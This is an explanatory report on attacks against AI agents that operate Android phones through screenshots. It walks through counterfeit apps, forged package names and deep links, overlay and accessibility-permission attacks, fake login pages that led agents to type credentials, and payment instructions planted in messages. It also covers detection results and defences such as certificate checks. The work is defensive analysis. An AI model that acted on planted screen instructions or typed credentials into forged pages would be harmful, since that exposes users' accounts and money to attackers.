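# Security risks of screen-based AI agents on smartphones: look-alike interfaces, fake apps and injected instructions

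## How a phone agent reads and operates the screen

A phone agent is a program in which a language model reads a phone's screen and operates apps for the user by tapping, swiping and typing. The user states a task in ordinary words, such as reordering last week's groceries or booking a ride to the airport, and the agent works through the same pages and buttons that a person would. The main attraction is that an agent can in principle use any app on the phone without any work from the app's developer. Relying on the screen also creates security problems, because developers design screens for people, who know things that the screen does not show. A person looking at a login page knows, for example, which icon they just pressed and whether they were expecting a message. An agent has less of this context, so a counterfeit app, a look-alike button or an instruction planted in a message can steer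 it.

The two clearest examples of such agents on general sale are from Google and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. McCullough (2026) announced screen automation for Google's Gemini assistant in *The Intelligent OS* in February 2026. It would run on Samsung's Galaxy S26 and some Pixel 10 phones, at first for food delivery, grocery and ride-hailing apps in the US and Korea. The rollout began in March with six apps. Siddiqui (2026), in *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, found that the list of supported apps Google sends to phones contained 114 by 12 November. By then Google was also extending the feature to the UK, India and Japan. Singh (2026), in *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, had Gemini compare Uber fares, fill a grocery basket and repeat an old coffee order. He was satisfied with the results, though the grocery and coffee orders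 took some back-and-forth.

ByteDance's agent, the Doubao Mobile Assistant, went on sale as a technical preview in December 2025 on the Nubia M153, a ZTE phone. A consumer version followed in September 2026 on the Nubia NaviX Ultra. Global Times' *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* describes that version's phone-operating function as a beta that works through simulated taps and supported tools. By mid-October, 155 apps had refused it access, including WeChat, Taobao and those of several banks, according to 萬 in *字節豆包手機推AI自動操作App 微信、淘寶等155款應用拒接入*.

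It is less clear how much other Chinese makers' agents operate through the screen. Oppo, Vivo and Honor all presented operating systems built around agents in September, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese phone makers integrate agentic AI into new models* (2026), but an agent that works "across apps" does not necessarily tap through them. Honor's assistant YOYO uses a direct software interface where an app offers one and taps the screen where none exists. The company told 李 (2026), in *一句话调动十几个App，手机厂商抢夺AI时代的“调度权”*, that it had built and tested the automatic tapping and was waiting for regulators to approve it. Xiaomi's miClaw runs with high privileges and can call more than 50 system tools, according to 杨 (2026), in *从聊天到办事*, but this does not show how much of its work goes through the screen.

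### One payment, step by step

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reverse-engineered nine phone agents and, in *From Assistants to Adversaries*, describe a workflow common to them. They illustrate it with a WeChat message reminding someone of a meeting. If a user instead tells an agent to send Maria 40 dollars for dinner, in a messaging app that also handles payments, the agent follows the same workflow through a few more screens.

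The agent splits the instruction into smaller jobs: open the messaging app, find Maria, open the payment page, enter the amount, confirm. To open the app, it either taps the icon on the home screen or sends Android a direct request for a particular page. It then captures the screen, which now shows a list of conversations. Many agents draw numbered boxes around everything that looks tappable, then pass the picture to the model with the original instruction and a record of the actions so far. The model finds Maria's name in box 3 and returns a short structured answer giving the action (a tap) and its target (box 3). Ordinary program code turns this into a touch on the screen.

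Some models return a position instead of a box number. *Control an Android Phone with Gemini 3.5 Flash Computer Use* describes a set-up in which the model gives each point on a grid running from 0 to 999 in both directions, and a small program on a computer converts the point to pixels. On a screen 1,080 pixels wide and 2,400 high, the grid point (500, 900) is about 540 pixels across and 2,160 down. The phone receives only a touch at that spot, with no information about the intended target, so if a different button is there, that button gets pressed.

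After Maria's conversation opens, the agent takes a new screenshot, and the model uses it to check whether the tap worked before picking the next action. The agent taps the payment button, taps the amount field, types the digits and taps the confirm button, taking a new screenshot after each action. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, divide the same loop into seven steps for agents that run from a computer. The loop ends when the model reports success, when the agent hits an error it cannot recover from, or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds. In every round, the model takes in material that the user did not write. On the way to Maria's conversation, it may read the opening lines of a dozen other people's messages, the names those people chose for themselves, and any notification that appears.

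Some agents follow hand-written scripts and use the model mainly to understand the request, while others let the model decide each step. Wu and colleagues found that phone makers' own agents tend to use scripts for stability. Scripted agents can handle fewer tasks, but they presumably also give an attacker fewer decisions to influence.

Commercial agents tend to stop before the final tap. Gemini hands the checkout page to the user for payment. Doubao refused to transfer money or delete email when Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Blind Gods and Broken Screens*. A handover protects the final tap, but the agent has already chosen the recipient and filled in the amount on the page the user confirms, and a hurried user may not check either.

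### Reading: a picture or a list of elements

The screenshot channel is the picture of the screen that the model receives. Some agents run text recognition on the picture, use a separate detector to find icons, and match the text to the icons by position. More advanced agents give the whole picture to a multimodal model, which takes images as well as text.

The alternative is the accessibility tree, which some papers call the view tree. It is Android's machine-readable list of the elements on screen, built so that screen readers can read an interface aloud to blind users. For the payment page, it would list the amount field and the confirm button, along with each one's type, text and position and whether it responds to taps. Entries can also carry internal identifiers. Wu and colleagues point out that the name field on a WeChat contact card has one, so an agent can find that field without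 interpreting an image.

The tree gives exact positions, but it holds only what the app exposes, and a game or custom-drawn page may expose very little. A screenshot works for every app, but the model has to find the button itself. Screenshots are currently the more common input. Four of the five open-source agents that Zhang and colleagues tested read only screenshots, and the fifth, MobA, combined them with a list of elements. *Android Computer Control*, from Google's Android Developers documentation, also describes an assistant that navigates by analysing screenshots. A screenshot doesn't reliably show which app or person produced a given part of it.

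### Acting: three ways past the wall between apps

Android isolates apps from one another, which developers call sandboxing. Each app runs under its own user ID with its own private storage, so a torch app cannot open the messaging app's conversations or press its buttons. This isolation is the foundation of security on the phone. A phone agent has to operate other apps, so it needs a permitted way around the isolation.

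Research prototypes mostly use a debugging link. On Android this is the Android Debug Bridge, which lets a developer take screenshots, send touches and enter text from a computer connected to the phone by cable or Wi-Fi. Mobile-Agent-v3, an open-source agent from Alibaba, is one example. The agent program runs on the computer, and the user must first switch on the phone's debugging mode. Zhang and colleagues object that this turns an interface meant for developers into a constant way into an everyday phone. Their objection seems right, though few people outside research and software testing are likely to run an agent this way.

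An agent can also be an ordinary app that uses Android's accessibility service. AutoGLM, from the Chinese AI company Zhipu, is the usual example. The user installs it and grants it the accessibility permission, which exists for tools that help disabled people use a phone. AutoGLM can then read the elements in other apps' windows and tap, scroll and enter text there, while a model in the cloud chooses the actions. The agent doesn't need a separate computer and runs on phones from many makers.

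System privileges are the most powerful of the three. A system-level agent comes built into the phone and holds permissions that ordinary apps cannot get. Google's version is a framework called Computer Control, open only to assistants that the phone's maker has preloaded. The assistant requests a session for up to six named apps, which the user allows or refuses in an Android dialog. The apps then run on a virtual display, a second screen that exists only in memory, where the assistant takes screenshots and sends taps and text. Only one session can be active at a time. The user can watch live and take over at any point.

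Some products use more than one method. Wu and colleagues examined four commercial agents, labelled A to D. All four used the accessibility service, and two could also inject touches at the operating-system level.

### What Doubao's privileges allow

Doubao is the system-level agent that outside researchers have described in most detail. Zou and colleagues listed the permissions of its three main components. The one that does the tapping, AutoAction, can:

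- read the frame buffer, the memory that holds the finished picture on its way to the display;
- inject touches and key presses into any app;
- see which apps are running, change their order and close them;
- run apps on a virtual display, so that the agent works in one while the user looks at something else.

A second component can record audio, read protected system settings and list every app on the phone. The third can draw windows over other apps and read shared files.

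AutoAction also has permission to capture pages that apps have protected against screenshots, as banking apps commonly do. In the researchers' tests, however, Doubao's screenshot still failed on a protected page, so the agent evidently did not use that permission. Similarly, its privileges would let it press the button to send money, but a rule that ByteDance added stops it from doing so.

Zou and colleagues call this set of permissions "God Mode" and argue that anyone who took control of the agent would control the whole phone. That seems right, but they inferred it from the permissions, and they were also arguing for a replacement they had designed. Their paper dates from February 2026, seven months before the consumer version, so it describes the permissions of the earlier release, which ByteDance may have changed since.

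### How Android identifies apps, and what it lets them do to each other

Any developer can give an app the same icon and display name as another app, so neither proves where an app came from. The package name, a text identifier such as com.example.bank, is more restricted because a phone accepts only one app under a given name. But developers choose package names too, and can pick one that differs from a bank's by a letter.

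The signing certificate, which ties an installed app to the holder of a developer key, is much harder to imitate. The developer signs each release with that key, and Android rejects an update to an installed app if the signature does not match. A forger can copy the app's icon, display name and page designs but cannot produce its signature. Siddiqui found that Google's list for Gemini pairs each package name with a certificate, so that only the official Play Store version of an app qualifies.

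A deep link is an address that opens a particular page inside an app. Agents use them because one link can replace four or five taps. Their weakness is that several apps can register for the same kind of address, unless Android has confirmed through a web domain which app the address belongs to.

Two permissions let one app affect what happens on another's screen. The overlay permission, which the user grants on a settings page, lets an app draw a window on top of another app, as floating chat bubbles and night-time screen dimmers do. The accessibility permission goes much further, letting an app read the contents of other apps' windows and tap in them. AutoGLM needs it for these abilities, and makers of malicious software want it for the same reason. Android shows a warning before the user grants it, but many legitimate tools also ask for it, and people get used to agreeing.

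### Four attackers

A reported attack is hard to assess without knowing what the attacker had to control beforehand. In nearly all published attacks, the attacker starts from one of four positions.

The *content-only attacker* has no software on the phone. They write a message, email, post or product listing and wait for an agent to read it. In the payment task, this could be anyone whose message appears above Maria's in the conversation list. The attacker cannot alter the app's buttons and may never learn whether the attempt worked, but the attack requires almost no resources and can target almost anyone with a phone number.

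An *app with no special permission* is typically a harmless-looking game or small utility that the user has to install first. It is still isolated, but it controls its own appearance, so it can imitate another app and wait for the agent to open it. Badly protected agents give it more ways to attack. One of the seven attacks that Zhang and colleagues built steals data through the agent's own communication channels and needs no permissions.

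A malicious app with permission to draw overlays can put its own text or buttons on top of the genuine messaging app, and the agent's screenshot will contain both. This is the *overlay attacker*. Wu and colleagues mainly consider this kind of attacker, and they assume that a benign-looking app has obtained the permission by deceiving the user or simply by asking. Two of the seven attacks by Zhang and colleagues depend on overlays.

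The *accessibility attacker* can do even more. Its app has accessibility permission, so it can track which page the agent has open, read that page and choose when to act. Two more of the seven attacks need this permission, and the malicious helper app that Zou and colleagues tested against Doubao had both accessibility and overlay permissions. Such results are weaker evidence about agents in particular, because part of the danger exists without one: an app with accessibility permission could open the payment page and tap through much of it by itself.

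One of the remaining attacks by Zhang and colleagues needs access to shared storage, where some agents that use the debugging link leave screenshots for the computer to collect. The requirements of the last attack depend on how the attacker delivers it. An attacker who had broken into Android itself, tampered with the agent's code or compromised the model behind it would have little need to forge a screen, and the researchers exclude such attackers.

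Nearly all the evidence is about Android. Wu, Zhang, Zou and their colleagues ran their experiments on Android, and the launches by Google and ByteDance were also on Android. Apple's iOS gives ordinary apps no comparable overlay function and no permission, like Android's accessibility service, to operate other apps, so the overlay attacker and the accessibility attacker have no direct counterpart on an iPhone. The content-only attacker does, because the operating system only has to display the planted message.

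## Why pixels do not show who drew them

Several programs usually draw an Android phone's screen at the same time. While the payment page for Maria is open, the messaging app draws the page, the system draws the clock and battery level, and another app's chat bubble may float over one corner. Each program draws into its own block of memory, called a buffer. According to Android Open Source Project's *SurfaceFlinger and WindowManager*, a system component called WindowManager tracks every window, including its position and which windows are in front of it. It passes this information to SurfaceFlinger, which combines the buffers into the picture on the display.

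Android has a lot of information about each window while it assembles the picture, but the finished picture contains none of it. When an agent requests a screenshot through the accessibility service, it receives the pixels, a description of their colour format and a timestamp, according to Android Developers' *AccessibilityService.ScreenshotResult*. The result does not record which app drew a confirm button.

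Android Developers' *Class android.accessibilityservice.AccessibilityService* lists a newer function that captures a single window instead of the whole screen, so an agent could leave the chat bubble out. But much of the merging happens inside the app. A messaging app puts the names, photos and words of a dozen people into one window, next to its own buttons, and Android has no record of who wrote what. *MIRAGE* (2026), a study of attacks through comments and other user-written content, also states that an agent that sees only rendered pixels cannot reliably separate the app's own interface from text that its users wrote. Provenance, or reliable information about which app or person produced a piece of content, is lost partly in the app and partly in Android.

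### Two states, one picture

Suppose a phone shows either the genuine bank app's login page or a counterfeit app's copy of it, identical in every pixel. An agent that receives only the screenshot gets the same input in both cases. It will therefore type the password into both pages or refuse both, unless it chooses at random, in which case the odds of each action are the same on both pages. A more capable model could not tell the pages apart either, because the screenshots are identical.

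*Right Screen, Wrong Transition* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a detector, a program that scores a screen for signs of attack, can do no better than guessing on the paper's test if it looks only at the resulting screen. The test contains 222 pairs. In each pair, the same login screen appears once as the genuine result of a tap and once as the result of a hijacked one. Detectors are measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores above a randomly chosen legitimate case, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A detector that sees only the resulting screen must score both cases in a pair the same, so the attacks and the legitimate cases get the same set of scores and the expected AUC is exactly 0.5. The proof assumes nothing else about how the detector works, so it also applies to future detectors of this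 kind.

### When refusing pays

An agent could avoid every forgery by refusing all login pages, but then it would be useless for any task that needs a login. Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. Let p be the chance that a login page is a forgery, B the benefit of proceeding on a genuine page and L the loss from proceeding on a forged one. Refusing gains and loses nothing. Proceeding is worth (1 − p)B − pL on average, so refusing pays only when

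pL > (1 − p)B, or equivalently p > B / (B + L).

With B = 1 and L = 500, the threshold is p = 1/501, or about 0.2%.

Suppose one login page in 10,000 is a forgery. Over 10,000 pages, an agent that always proceeds gains 9,999 from the genuine pages and loses 500 to the forgery, for a net gain of 9,499. An agent that always refuses gains nothing. Refusing half the pages at random would stop half the forgeries but also half the genuine logins. Always proceeding is therefore the best of these policies, although it lets every perfect copy succeed. In a laboratory test with perfect copies, this agent would have an attack success rate of 100%, even though no other policy based on the picture alone would serve its user better.

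If one page in 100 is a forgery, the same agent would gain 9,900 and lose 50,000 by proceeding. It should then refuse every page, which would stop every forgery but leave the agent unable to log in to anything. The rate is also unlikely to stay fixed, because agents that always proceed make forgery more profitable and give attackers a reason to produce more of it.

Asking the user is often better than either policy. If c is the inconvenience of an interruption and the user always judges correctly, asking beats proceeding whenever pL is greater than c. At one forgery in 10,000, pL is 0.05, so asking is worthwhile if the inconvenience is less than a twentieth of the benefit of logging in. For a large payment, L is much higher, so the case for handing the final step to the user, as Gemini does at checkout, is stronger. The assumption that the user always judges correctly is optimistic, though,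 because the user sees the same forged page.

### What can break the tie

Many real forgeries have flaws, such as an outdated logo or a misspelled name, that a good enough model could in principle notice. Current agents don't seem to make much use of such clues. *MIRAGE* found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how plausible its planted content looked and whether the attack worked. That result concerns user-written content and may not carry over to login pages, but it suggests that an attacker doesn't always need a perfect copy.

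The agent also knows what it did just before the page appeared, and this can change p considerably. A login page is normal after a tap on "Sign in" but suspicious after a tap on "View order". When Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave the models the previous screen and the action as well as the resulting screen, Gemini 3.7 Flash reached an AUC of 0.995 and GPT-5.6 Luna reached 0.988. Three people who judged 40 of the cases averaged 0.958. Some small models, such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B with an AUC of 0.574, gained little from the extra information.

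In the invented example, with one forgery in 10,000, the agent should refuse once it has evidence about 20 times as likely if the page is forged as if it is genuine. A login page after "View order" could easily be evidence that strong. An expected login page would lower p below its starting value.

A careful attack would be harder to detect than these test cases. The researchers made each hijacked case by taking a login screen from an unrelated recording and placing it after the tap, so the screen often had little to do with what came before. A real attacker can wait for a better moment. Zhang, Xie and colleagues had their malicious app wait until WeChat opened and then show a copy of WeChat's login page. All five agents in their tests entered the credentials in all 20 trials. If the whole sequence of screens and actions matches a genuine login, the agent again cannot tell the two apart from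 this history.

Unexpected screens also have harmless causes, such as notifications and redesigned pages. The models in *Right Screen, Wrong Transition* were poor at telling hijacks from harmless surprises, with AUCs between 0.512 and 0.614, though the researchers had asked them only whether the result fitted the action. A small classifier trained to recognise harm reached 0.953. An agent that stopped at every surprise, without a similar classifier to filter out the harmless ones, would probably stop too often for people to keep using it.

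Information from outside the picture can settle some cases. For example, an agent can tell a counterfeit bank app from the genuine one by checking the signing certificate of the app in the foreground. This check does not detect an overlay on top of the genuine app or a false message inside it. Zhang, Xie and colleagues point out that Android gives third-party agents no trusted indicator for telling a genuine system dialog from one drawn by an attacker. They suggest that the platform could cryptographically sign important interface elements. A structured interface would go further by letting the agent use the app without interpreting a picture.

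### What the accessibility tree adds

The accessibility tree provides part of the information about origin that pixels lack. Its entries include the package name of the app they come from and the window they belong to, according to Android Developers' *AccessibilityNodeInfo*. An agent that reads the tree could therefore notice that a confirm button belongs to a different app from the page around it.

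Android also checks the package name. A 2018 security fix, akirilov's *Prevent reporting fake package name*, made the system compare the name on each entry with those the supplying app may legitimately use, and replace a false name with a valid one. This establishes only which installed package supplied the entry, so the agent still needs the signing certificate to know whether that package is the bank's.

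The app supplies most of the tree's other contents. Android Developers' *Make composables more accessible* explains that developers declare an element's role, label, state and available actions, and a custom-drawn element "is free to report itself" as any set of entries. A counterfeit app can therefore copy both the appearance and the labels of the genuine login page. It could also draw a button marked "Pay" and label it "Cancel" in the tree. *When Agents See Differently* (2026) adds that the tree can hold descriptions that do not appear on screen, and controls too small or too transparent for a person to use. The package name does not show who wrote a message, because everything in the conversation list comes from the messaging app, whether Maria or a stranger wrote it.

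Comparing the tree with the screenshot would catch some attacks. Wu and colleagues found that agents differed starkly in how vulnerable they were to interference with the tree, and they recommend cross-checking several sources. This works best when the attacker controls only one source. An app that draws its own page and writes the tree entries for it can make the screenshot and the tree agree.

### Orders and data in the same context

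Even if an agent could identify which app drew each part of the screen, it could still obey the wrong person. The model receives the user's request and the screen's contents in one context window, which is all it can use to choose the next action. Zou and colleagues call this "context mixing". Android keeps apps apart, but nothing comparable separates the user's instructions from other text the agent reads. If a message in the conversation list contains an instruction to pay someone other than Maria, the model may treat it as part of its task.

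Zou and colleagues write that the model gives such a message the same priority as a system command. That is probably too strong in general, because developers train models to put the user's instructions first. But this training only makes the model less likely to obey the message.

Forged screens and planted instructions need different remedies. An agent that knows a stranger wrote a message may still follow the instructions in it. Refusing to take instructions from the screen would prevent this, but the agent could still type a password into a perfect copy of the bank's login page, because the instruction to log in came from its user.

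Agents can't ignore every on-screen instruction. Apps legitimately ask people to enter a six-digit code, choose a delivery time or accept new terms, and an agent that skipped these steps would leave many tasks unfinished. A more sensible rule would be to follow requests that come from the app the user chose and fit the task, and to treat other people's text only as information. But to apply that rule, the agent needs to know where the text came from. *MobileProbe* (2026), a security evaluation of phone agents, states that the agent uses what is on the screen as part of its task context but has no reliable built-in way to tell legitimate interface content from material that an attacker has inserted.

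### People looking at the same screen

People also have trouble telling a perfect copy of an app's screen from the original. Bianchi, Corbetta and colleagues argued in *What the App is That?* (2015) that Android gave users no way to know which app they were using. They built a modified version that showed a green lock and the developer's verified company name in the navigation bar, the strip at the bottom of the screen with the back and home buttons. The lock turned yellow and half-open if another app had a window on top, and unverified apps got no lock.

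Ordinary apps could not draw on this bar, but a fullscreen app could hide it and display an imitation. The researchers therefore added a secret image, such as a dog, which each user picked from about a hundred. The genuine bar showed this image beside the lock, and a malicious app had no way to determine which image to copy.

They tested the design on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Of the 347 who finished, 308 gave usable results. The participants operated an emulated Android phone in their browser and opened the Facebook app in four randomly ordered tasks. Two tasks showed the real app. In a third, a malicious app placed a copy of Facebook's login page over it but left the navigation bar untouched. In the fourth, the malicious app took over the full screen. For participants with the indicator, it also imitated the lock but showed the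 wrong secret image. Both copies of Facebook were pixel-perfect. After each task, participants said whether they had used the original app.

| Share of participants who | Ordinary Android (99 people) | Indicator, no warning (93) | Indicator, explanation and warning (116) |
|---|---|---|---|
| recognised the standard fake | 19% | 65% | 69% |
| recognised the fullscreen fake | 17% | 76% | 74% |
| accepted the real app both times | 68% | 75% | 73% |
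| answered all four correctly | 2% | 54% | 57% |

On ordinary Android, most people noticed nothing, and written comments indicated that the two who got everything right had been lucky. Participants did much better with the indicator. Explaining it and warning of attacks added little, with no significant improvement in the share who answered everything correctly. The results may somewhat overstate the indicator's benefit, because participants had chosen their secret image just before the test and were probably more alert to it than they would be after months of use. Even so, more than 40% of participants with the indicator got at least one of the four answers wrong.

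An agent could not use this indicator as a person does. Bianchi and colleagues kept the secret image out of screenshots so that malicious apps could not learn it, which means an agent working from a screenshot would miss the one clue that exposes the fullscreen fake. Android could instead give the agent the app's verified identity directly, and the agent could check it before every login without getting tired or forgetting.

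## Fake apps and mistaken app identity

A phone agent usually has to open an app before doing anything useful, and opening the wrong one undermines every later step. If a user asks for a bank transfer and the agent opens a counterfeit banking app, the attacker controls the login page, the displayed balance and the success message. Android has reliable information about which app is which, but the usual ways of opening an app make little use of it.

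### Icon, package name and deep link

An agent that uses a phone the way a person does opens an app by finding its icon and label on the home screen and tapping it. If a fake app has copied both, the screen may show two identical WeChat icons side by side. The model can then distinguish them only by position, which doesn't show which one is genuine.

Other agents skip the home screen and send Android the package name of the app they want. Android opens only the app with exactly that name, whatever its icon looks like, so a fake app whose package name differs from the real app's by one letter won't open. But if the agent finds the package name by searching the installed apps for the label "WeChat", a fake app that copies the label can still lead it to request the wrong package name.

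The deep link an agent sends to open an app often contains details of the task, such as a search term or a destination. If an impostor app has registered for the same kind of link and Android opens that app, the attacker controls the next screen the agent sees and receives those details.

### What Android guarantees

According to the Android Open Source Project, Google Play or the phone's installer rejects any app that isn't signed. But developers can generate their own signing certificates, so a fake bank app can have a valid signature. The signature proves only that the app comes from whoever holds its signing key. To detect the fake, an agent has to know which certificate the real bank uses.

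The limit of one app per package name is stricter, but it applies to one phone at a time. According to Google's *How app updates work*, Android treats a second app with the same name as an update and accepts it only if:

- its signing certificate matches that of the installed app, or it carries valid proof that the developer has moved to a new key;
- its version number is at least as high as the installed one.

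To install anything else under that name, the user must first remove the existing app, which erases its data.

These conditions protect an app only if it is already on the phone. Someone who has never installed their bank's app could download a forgery with the same package name from a website, and Android would have no earlier certificate to compare it with.

An agent could fill this gap by keeping its own list of genuine certificates, as Google does for Gemini. The list takes some upkeep, because a developer may publish the same app in several stores under one package name but with different signing keys. If the list had only the Google Play certificate, the agent would reject a genuine copy from another store. For a banking app, that is probably better than accepting a fake, though it would annoy people who don't use Google Play.

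Deep links have weaker protection. Since Android 12, an app can open web links to a domain only if Android has verified the app's connection to that domain or the user has selected the app in the settings. But many apps also use private address types that begin with the app's own name instead of a web domain, and Android has no website to check these against.

Google is making forged package names harder to distribute. Google's *Android developer verification* describes a programme in which developers prove their identity and register each package name with its signing key. The checks began on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, for apps from seven stores. They will start worldwide in January 2027 and extend to every source of apps over several months, according to Help Net Security's *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (2026). Registered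 apps already account for more than 99% of installs.

The programme deliberately allows some exceptions. Experienced users can still install unregistered apps after extra safeguards, students and hobbyists can share apps with up to 50 devices without an identity check, and installation over the debugging link is unchanged. Google also warns that when a package name is already in use, more than one developer may end up using it after a review. Registration covers names and keys, so a verified developer could still copy WeChat's icon, but would do so under their real identity.

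### How nine agents fared

Wu and colleagues tested what agents do when an impostor app is already on the phone. Their test framework, AgentScan, installs malicious apps, gives the agent an ordinary task and records whether the attack works. In 2025 they ran 11 types of attack on nine agents: five open research frameworks and the four commercial agents labelled A to D. All five open frameworks used GPT-4o, so differences among them come from the agents' design. The tasks, such as setting an alarm or sending a message, came from a set of 44.

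The researchers tested each attack on the model or the screen ten times per agent. For attacks on the agent's use of Android functions, which include forged package names and deep links, they reported only whether the attacks worked. Every agent was vulnerable to several of the 11 attacks, with an average of 6.3.

Three of the attacks concerned app identity. For the icon test, Wu and colleagues copied ten popular apps, including WeChat, Telegram and Google Maps, keeping the icons and names but changing the package names. They forged three apps for the package-name test, and for the deep-link test they built an app that registered for addresses belonging to two other apps.

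| Attack | Mobile-Agent, Mobile-Agent-v2, AppAgent | AutoDroid, DroidBot-GPT | Commercial agents A to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied icon and name | worked in 10 of 10 trials on each | not applicable | failed on all four |
| Forged package name | failed on all three | not applicable | worked on all four |
| Forged deep link | failed on all three | not applicable | worked on all four |

The two groups of agents have opposite results because they open apps differently. Mobile-Agent, Mobile-Agent-v2 and AppAgent have no separate component for launching apps, so they look for an icon and tap it. The commercial agents send Android a package name or a deep link. Copied icons could not affect the commercial agents, and forged links did not affect the three frameworks because they don't use links to open apps. AutoDroid and DroidBot-GPT presumably fall outside the comparison because they work inside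 an app that is already open.

None of this shows that either group checked whether an app was genuine. An attacker could also combine the methods by giving a fake app both WeChat's package name and its icon. This would probably fool both kinds of agent, since the kind that taps icons would find only the fake on the home screen.

The perfect score for copied icons is a little odd. All three frameworks picked the fake ten times in a row, which an agent choosing at random between two identical icons would do only about once in 1,000 attempts (½ to the power of 10). Either the fake was in a more prominent position or the genuine icon was not on the same page, but Wu and colleagues don't describe the layout. An attacker who cannot control where the icon appears might succeed less often, although even a 50% chance of opening a fake banking app is far too high.

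A newer model than GPT-4o would have the same difficulty with two identical icons. Changes to the agent helped more. Wu and colleagues tied Mobile-Agent-v2's taps more closely to the view tree, tightened the match between instructions and on-screen text, and added a check of the screen before each action. Fake icons then no longer fooled the agent. They did not report which change was responsible. The tree alone would probably not have been enough, because the home-screen app supplies the entry for an icon, whichever app the icon opens.

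### If the real app is already installed

Before running the package-name test, Wu and colleagues replaced the genuine WeChat, Google Maps and Clock apps with forgeries, which would be hard to do in a real attack. If the real WeChat were still on the phone, Android would block the forged one from being installed because its certificate does not match. An attacker would have to persuade the user to delete WeChat, lose the data stored in it and install the forgery. Replacing Clock would be even harder, since users usually cannot fully remove an app that came with the phone.

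The test therefore shows what commercial agents do after a fake app has replaced the real one, but not how an attacker would make the replacement. People who don't have the real app yet are most at risk, such as someone setting up a new phone from download links. An agent could also install a fake app by mistake. One of the ordinary tasks in AgentScan was to download WeChat from an app store, where an agent has to choose among search results by name and icon.

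Forged deep links are a more practical threat, because Android lets a fake app and the genuine one register for the same address. Wu and colleagues intercepted links to Meituan, a Chinese delivery service, and to the navigation app Amap. The Meituan link contained the user's search terms, and the Amap link contained the start and end of a journey, which could be the user's home and workplace. Both links used private address types, which Android's verification of web domains does not cover.

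Wu and colleagues don't report whether the genuine apps were also on the phone, or whether Android displayed its usual menu for choosing between apps. If the menu appeared, the agent would have had to pick by name and icon, and a careful impostor copies both. The agent has to check the app's certificate before sending the link, because Android delivers the search term or the addresses along with it. The agent can also put the genuine app's package name in the request, so that Android delivers the link only to an app with that name. On a phone with the real Amap, the rule against duplicate package names would then protect the link as well.

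### Doubao and the counterfeit WeChat

Zou and colleagues found the same weakness in a commercial agent in early 2026. They installed counterfeit versions of WeChat and Gmail on a phone with the Doubao Mobile Assistant. When they asked the assistant to open WeChat and Gmail, it opened the counterfeits. The researchers conclude that Doubao relies on icons, text, package names and deep links without checking the apps' signatures.

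Zou and colleagues demonstrated this with screenshots and did not report the number of trials, so the test shows that Doubao could open a fake app but not how often it would. They also don't specify whether the real apps were present or which identifier the fakes had copied. Those details matter when comparing the result with AgentScan, where attacks using copied icons failed against every commercial agent. They also warn that credentials could be stolen, which is a reasonable extrapolation, but in this test Doubao only opened the apps and did not type a password into them.

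ByteDance's restrictions on Doubao might not help much against fake apps. Zou and colleagues observed that Doubao would not operate a growing number of sensitive apps, including banking and messaging apps. If it recognises those apps by package name, it would still operate a fake banking app with a new package name, even though the real one is blocked.

### Does identity matter after the launch?

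Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) left fake icons and names out of their security tests in *Mobile Probe*. They rated possible attacks by the privileges required, how reliably the agent would see the planted material, and how much the attacker could convey. Identity spoofing needs no special privileges, but they rated its reliability as low and noted that it can only make the agent misidentify an app. They argue that its influence is limited to the moment when the agent selects and launches an app.

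A fake app has limited opportunities to affect an agent. A fake WeChat, for example, has no effect if the task never opens WeChat or the agent is already in the real app. A planted message can reach an agent in the middle of a task and contain detailed instructions, so it is better suited than a fake app's icon to testing how agents respond to instructions.

The argument is less convincing about how much harm results, because a launch is brief but the agent spends the rest of the job in the app it opened. In AgentScan, agents that an attack had redirected kept working in the attacker's app. Launches are also frequent. Of the 83 attack scenarios that Jin and colleagues built, 47 involve more than one app.

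Their own tests also depend partly on app identity. One of the two attacks they kept is a fake dialog inside a repackaged app, an altered copy of someone else's app. An agent that checked certificates at launch would refuse the repackaged app because it lacks the original developer's signature, so the agent would never see the dialog.

### How apps identify agents

Apps also need a way to identify agents, because a press of "Pay" in WeChat could come from the user, an agent acting for the user, or malicious software. An agent on Android can identify WeChat by its certificate, but the agent has no comparable credential to show WeChat. Zou and colleagues point out that apps therefore have to either block legitimate agents or relax defences that also stop malware.

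This became a public dispute within days of the Nubia M153's release in December 2025. When users had Doubao operate WeChat, the app warned of an abnormal login environment and logged them out, Li, Lv and Zheng (2025) reported in *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*. Users said other apps, including Agricultural Bank of China's, had also blocked Doubao. Taobao and Alipay showed users warnings too, according to Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance's AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025), and ByteDance soon restricted what Doubao could do in finance, games and reward schemes.

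A WeChat representative said that the company had taken no specific action and that Doubao might have triggered existing security controls. This is plausible because an account operated by software that taps through a messaging app at odd intervals looks much like a hijacked one, and Doubao had no way to prove that the account wasn't hijacked.

But the app companies also have commercial reasons to keep agents out. An agent that orders dinner does not look at advertisements or browse other offers. In The Straits Times' *Pocket-size AI*, Kiranjeet Kaur of the market research firm IDC said that platforms want to keep direct contact with their users because they would otherwise lose control to another company. Outsiders cannot easily separate the two motives, since blocking an agent serves both.

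ByteDance has since introduced a Screen Automation Execution Protocol that lets developers decide whether Doubao may operate their app, down to particular pages and actions. When a 30-day consultation ended in October 2026, 151 apps had refused, according to Yicai's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao* (2026). Tencent, which owns WeChat, accounted for 65 of the 151 and Alibaba for 23. Another count from the same period was 155, possibly because ByteDance updates the list weekly. The list omits the developers' reasons, but it includes rival AI apps such as DeepSeek and Kimi, which suggests that fraud was not the only concern.

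The protocol determines what Doubao will do, provided ByteDance follows it. It does not help an app recognise Doubao, and a malicious agent would ignore the list. It also has not ended the confusion. On 24 September, users of the newer NaviX Ultra reported device warnings and forced logouts when they signed in to Tencent's game Honor of Kings. ByteDance said that Doubao had not operated the game. The cause remains unconfirmed, but the game may have reacted to something about the phone itself, in which case even people who never used the agent could have lost access.

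### Recognising an agent by its touch

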